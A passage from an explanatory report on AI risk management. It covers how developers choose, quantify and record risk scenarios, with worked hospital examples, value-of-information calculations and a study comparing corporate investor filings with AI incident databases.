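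A company can also skip outside testing of a new model for a particular risk if the model is similar enough to one the company has already judged safe. The new model must score no higher on the relevant benchmarks, apart from minor differences, and the company must not foresee any materially different scenario. A dangerous model could meet the second condition simply because nobody has thought of the scenario in which it causes harm.

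### Harm to the company and harm to others

Companies may also prefer to study risks that could cost them money. Direct evidence is scarce because internal risk registers are usually confidential, but companies listed in the United States have to tell investors in their filings about risks that matter to the business. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) compared these filings with 9,001 AI incidents from the three main incident databases. For 1,901 of the incidents, a company that provided or used the AI system had made suitable filings both before and after the incident.

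They used language models to sort the incidents and the filings under the 24 subdomains of the AI Risk Repository, and then checked whether each company had mentioned the relevant type of risk. For 950 incidents (50 per cent), the company had not mentioned the risk before or after the incident. For 845 it had mentioned the risk both before and after, for 99 only after, and for seven only before.

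In November 2024, for example, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. Google's parent company, Alphabet, mentioned this type of risk in its filings both before and after the incident. The same month, changes to Google's search engine cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60 to 80 per cent, but Alphabet did not mention that type of risk in either filing.

| Kind of harm | Never mentioned, earlier incidents | Never mentioned, 2024–26 |
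|---|---|---|
| System failures, such as errors and security flaws | 61% (2016–19) | 19% |
| Discrimination or toxic content that affects groups or society | 85% (before 2024) | 3% |
| Harm to social systems, such as disinformation and concentrated power | 99% (before 2024) | 96% |

Companies' filings now mention far more kinds of risk than before, but they still almost entirely omit harms to social systems. Differences between companies do not explain this, since the same gap appears within Alphabet alone. Alphabet had mentioned the relevant risk before 66 per cent of its system failures, but before none of its harms to social systems. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that companies mention a risk when somebody can make them pay for the harm. A person whose data leaks can sue or complain to a regulator, but no individual can easily claim compensation for news becoming less reliable.

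The study doesn't show that the companies ignored these risks internally, since filings are written for investors and a company might study a risk without mentioning it. It also excludes companies that don't make these filings, including OpenAI. The matching was generous, though, since a general sentence about the right type of risk counted as a match.

A team that starts from its company's published risks will have hardly any harms to the public on its list. It can check its selection by writing down who is harmed in each scenario and whether they could cause the company a financial loss. If every scenario ends in a lawsuit or lost customers, the team has probably selected risks to the company.

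### Dangerous details and slow harms

Some misuse scenarios are too dangerous to publish in full, because a precise account of how to make a weapon or disable a power station would help an attacker. The European code lets companies send their reports to the AI Office through a secure channel and use substitute tests where the real material is classified. But when scenarios aren't published, outsiders can't tell whether a company has a secret scenario for some danger or none at all. A company can reduce this uncertainty by publishing the kind of attacker, the target and the approximate harm while withholding the steps. It can also state how many scenarios it has withheld and let an independent specialist with the necessary clearance read them.

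The method of Murray and colleagues suits risks with an actor, a sequence of steps and a measurable harm. They don't claim it works for diffuse risks that build up through many effects over time, such as labour market disruption. A team that uses only this kind of model may drop diffuse risks because they don't fit, even if it considers them serious.

Assessors can sometimes treat a slow harm as a change in another scenario. In the hospital, one order in 1,000 ends in a wrong dose if pharmacists miss one in ten of the assistant's errors. If years of relying on the assistant weaken their skills until they miss one in five, that rate doubles. No single event starts this harm, but the hospital can measure it by planting wrong doses every year and counting how many the pharmacists miss. This approach leaves out some effects of lost skill, such as what happens to a profession that nobody wants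 to enter any more.

### How much risk the chosen scenarios hold

A decision-maker usually needs to know the whole risk, while the team has assessed only part of it. If the team can say what share of the risk its scenarios hold, the calculation is simple:

total risk = risk of the assessed scenarios / their share of the total

Suppose nine assessed scenarios have a combined expected loss of $9 billion a year. If they account for 60 per cent of the total risk, the total is $9 billion / 0.6 = $15 billion, of which $6 billion is unassessed. If they account for 30 per cent, the total is $9 billion / 0.3 = $30 billion, of which $21 billion is unassessed. A regulator with a limit of $20 billion would accept the risk in the first case and reject it in the second, even though the estimated loss from the nine scenarios is the same.

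The calculation requires that the scenarios don't overlap. In SaferAI's set, one scenario concerns criminals who steal and sell passwords, and the team counted losses from ransomware attacks that use those passwords. Two other scenarios are about ransomware. If $1 billion of losses were counted under both the seller and the attacker, the nine scenarios would add up to $8 billion once the duplicate was removed. If they made up 60 per cent of the total, that total would be about $13.3 billion.

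The estimates also have to be sound. Murray and colleagues warn that their method handles rare, enormous losses poorly and probably understates the risk where such losses matter. If such losses meant that the true figure for the nine scenarios was $12 billion rather than $9 billion, and those scenarios made up 60 per cent of the total, the total would be $20 billion.

The share is the weakest part of the calculation, because nobody can work it out exactly without knowing the total, which the team is trying to find. It is a share of the expected loss, so the number of scenarios doesn't show how large it is. Murray and colleagues looked for scenarios that cover a good proportion of common and damaging attacks, but they often had to narrow a scenario so that they could estimate it, which lowered the share.

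An honest team will therefore give a range for the share, and should calculate the total for each value in the range instead of using the middle value. If shares of 30 and 60 per cent are equally likely, the totals are $30 billion and $15 billion, which average $22.5 billion. Dividing by the average share of 45 per cent gives only $20 billion, because low shares raise the total by more than high shares reduce it.

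If the team has kept its rejected scenarios, it can estimate their total risk from a random sample. For example, if it spends an hour on each of 30 scenarios drawn from 300 and finds an average expected loss of $10 million a year, the 300 together would account for about $3 billion a year. But a random sample can easily miss a rare, costly scenario. If one rejected scenario accounts for $2 billion by itself, the team has only a one in ten chance of drawing it. The sample also provides no information about scenarios that nobody wrote.

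### Choosing by expected harm, worst case, variety or information

Several reasonable ways of choosing scenarios can produce different sets. Suppose the hospital can assess only two of these four scenarios in detail. The figures are rough estimates invented for this example.

| Scenario | Kind | Chance this year | Loss if it happens | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A child gets a double dose after a late record | Care routine | 90% | $1 million | $900,000 |
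| A missing unit leads to an overdose | Care routine | 30% | $2 million | $600,000 |
| An attacker changes recorded weights | Attack | 0.1% or 4%, equally likely | $20 million | $410,000 |
| A faulty update changes doses on every ward | Supplier | 1% | $30 million | $300,000 |

Choosing by expected harm selects the double-dose and missing-unit scenarios. This suits a hospital dividing up its safety budget, or a team that wants to estimate the total risk, because it captures the most risk with the fewest scenarios. However, the team needs rough estimates of expected harm before it has assessed any scenarios. Broad ratings such as those from the survey of 272 experts can help set an initial order, but they are too general to rank individual scenarios.

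A team that chooses the scenarios with the worst outcomes will pick the faulty update and the attack. This approach makes sense for emergency plans and for decisions that are hard to reverse, such as letting anyone download a powerful model. The team has to set some limit on what is credible, or it will end up choosing only increasingly far-fetched disasters.

A team that wants variety would choose the most harmful scenario from each of two kinds, the double dose and the attack. Variety is useful when the team doesn't trust its estimates, since an error about one kind of harm then affects only part of the set. It also helps in testing safeguards, because similar scenarios tend to reveal the same weakness.

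The last approach is to choose the scenarios where better information is most likely to change a decision, which economists call the value of information. Suppose the hospital can prevent the attack completely by paying $200,000 a year for extra security. Without further study it expects to lose $410,000, so it buys the protection. If a study could reveal the true chance of an attack, the hospital would do without the protection in the low case, where it expects to lose only $20,000, and buy it in the high case. Its average cost would be:

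0.5 × $20,000 + 0.5 × $200,000 = $110,000

The study is therefore worth up to $90,000 to the hospital. If nurses could prevent the double dose by recording each dose immediately, at a cost of $50,000 a year, no plausible finding would change the decision to do so. Further study of that scenario would then be worth nothing, even though it has the highest expected loss. Murray and colleagues recommend this approach for choosing experiments. They look for quantities whose uncertainty most affects the upper estimate of the risk, and for those on which experts disagree most.

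A developer deciding whether to release a model needs more than one of these approaches. If it can assess nine scenarios, it could choose five by expected harm, two by worst case and two from kinds of harm that the other seven leave out. It could then use the value of information to decide which of the nine to run expensive tests on. Agreeing on the split before anyone knows which scenarios it will exclude matters more than the exact numbers.

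### Keeping a record of rejected scenarios

With any approach, a team will reject some scenarios that later turn out to matter, so it should record the reason for each rejection in its risk register. An entry for a scenario that SaferAI's realism rule would exclude might look like the invented example below.

| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| The scenario in its author's words | A hobbyist uses an AI agent to break into a small town's water plant and stop the pumps |
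| Who proposed it, and when | A water engineer, March 2026 |
| The reason for rejecting it | Unrealistic, because hobbyists do not understand industrial controls |
| The evidence for that reason | Two advisers' opinions; no test of an AI agent on such controls |
| Rough likelihood and harm | Under 1% a year; 20,000 people without water for several days |
| Who disagreed | One adviser, who thought it possible within a year |
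| What would reopen it | An AI agent gets from an office network to industrial controls in a test without expert help |

The team should record the evidence for excluding a scenario on its own line, because "unrealistic" can mean that somebody tested the idea or that nobody in the discussion believed it. If the team merged the scenario with another, it should name the other one in the record and describe the differences. If the team rejected the scenario for lack of a suitable test, it should record which test would be needed. For a dangerous misuse scenario, the team can keep a short public entry and store the details separately.

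The condition for reopening a scenario should be an ability or an event rather than a date, since AI has mostly reached abilities sooner than recent forecasts predicted. The European code similarly requires a company to state the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting a risk would no longer hold. The company must also describe how it identified its risks, but the code doesn't expressly require a list of the scenarios it rejected.

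Someone also has to reread the record of rejected scenarios. A good time to do this is when the company updates its report to the AI Office, which the code can require after a serious incident or near miss involving a similar model. The company could then check whether the incident matches a scenario it rejected and, if so, which rule removed it.
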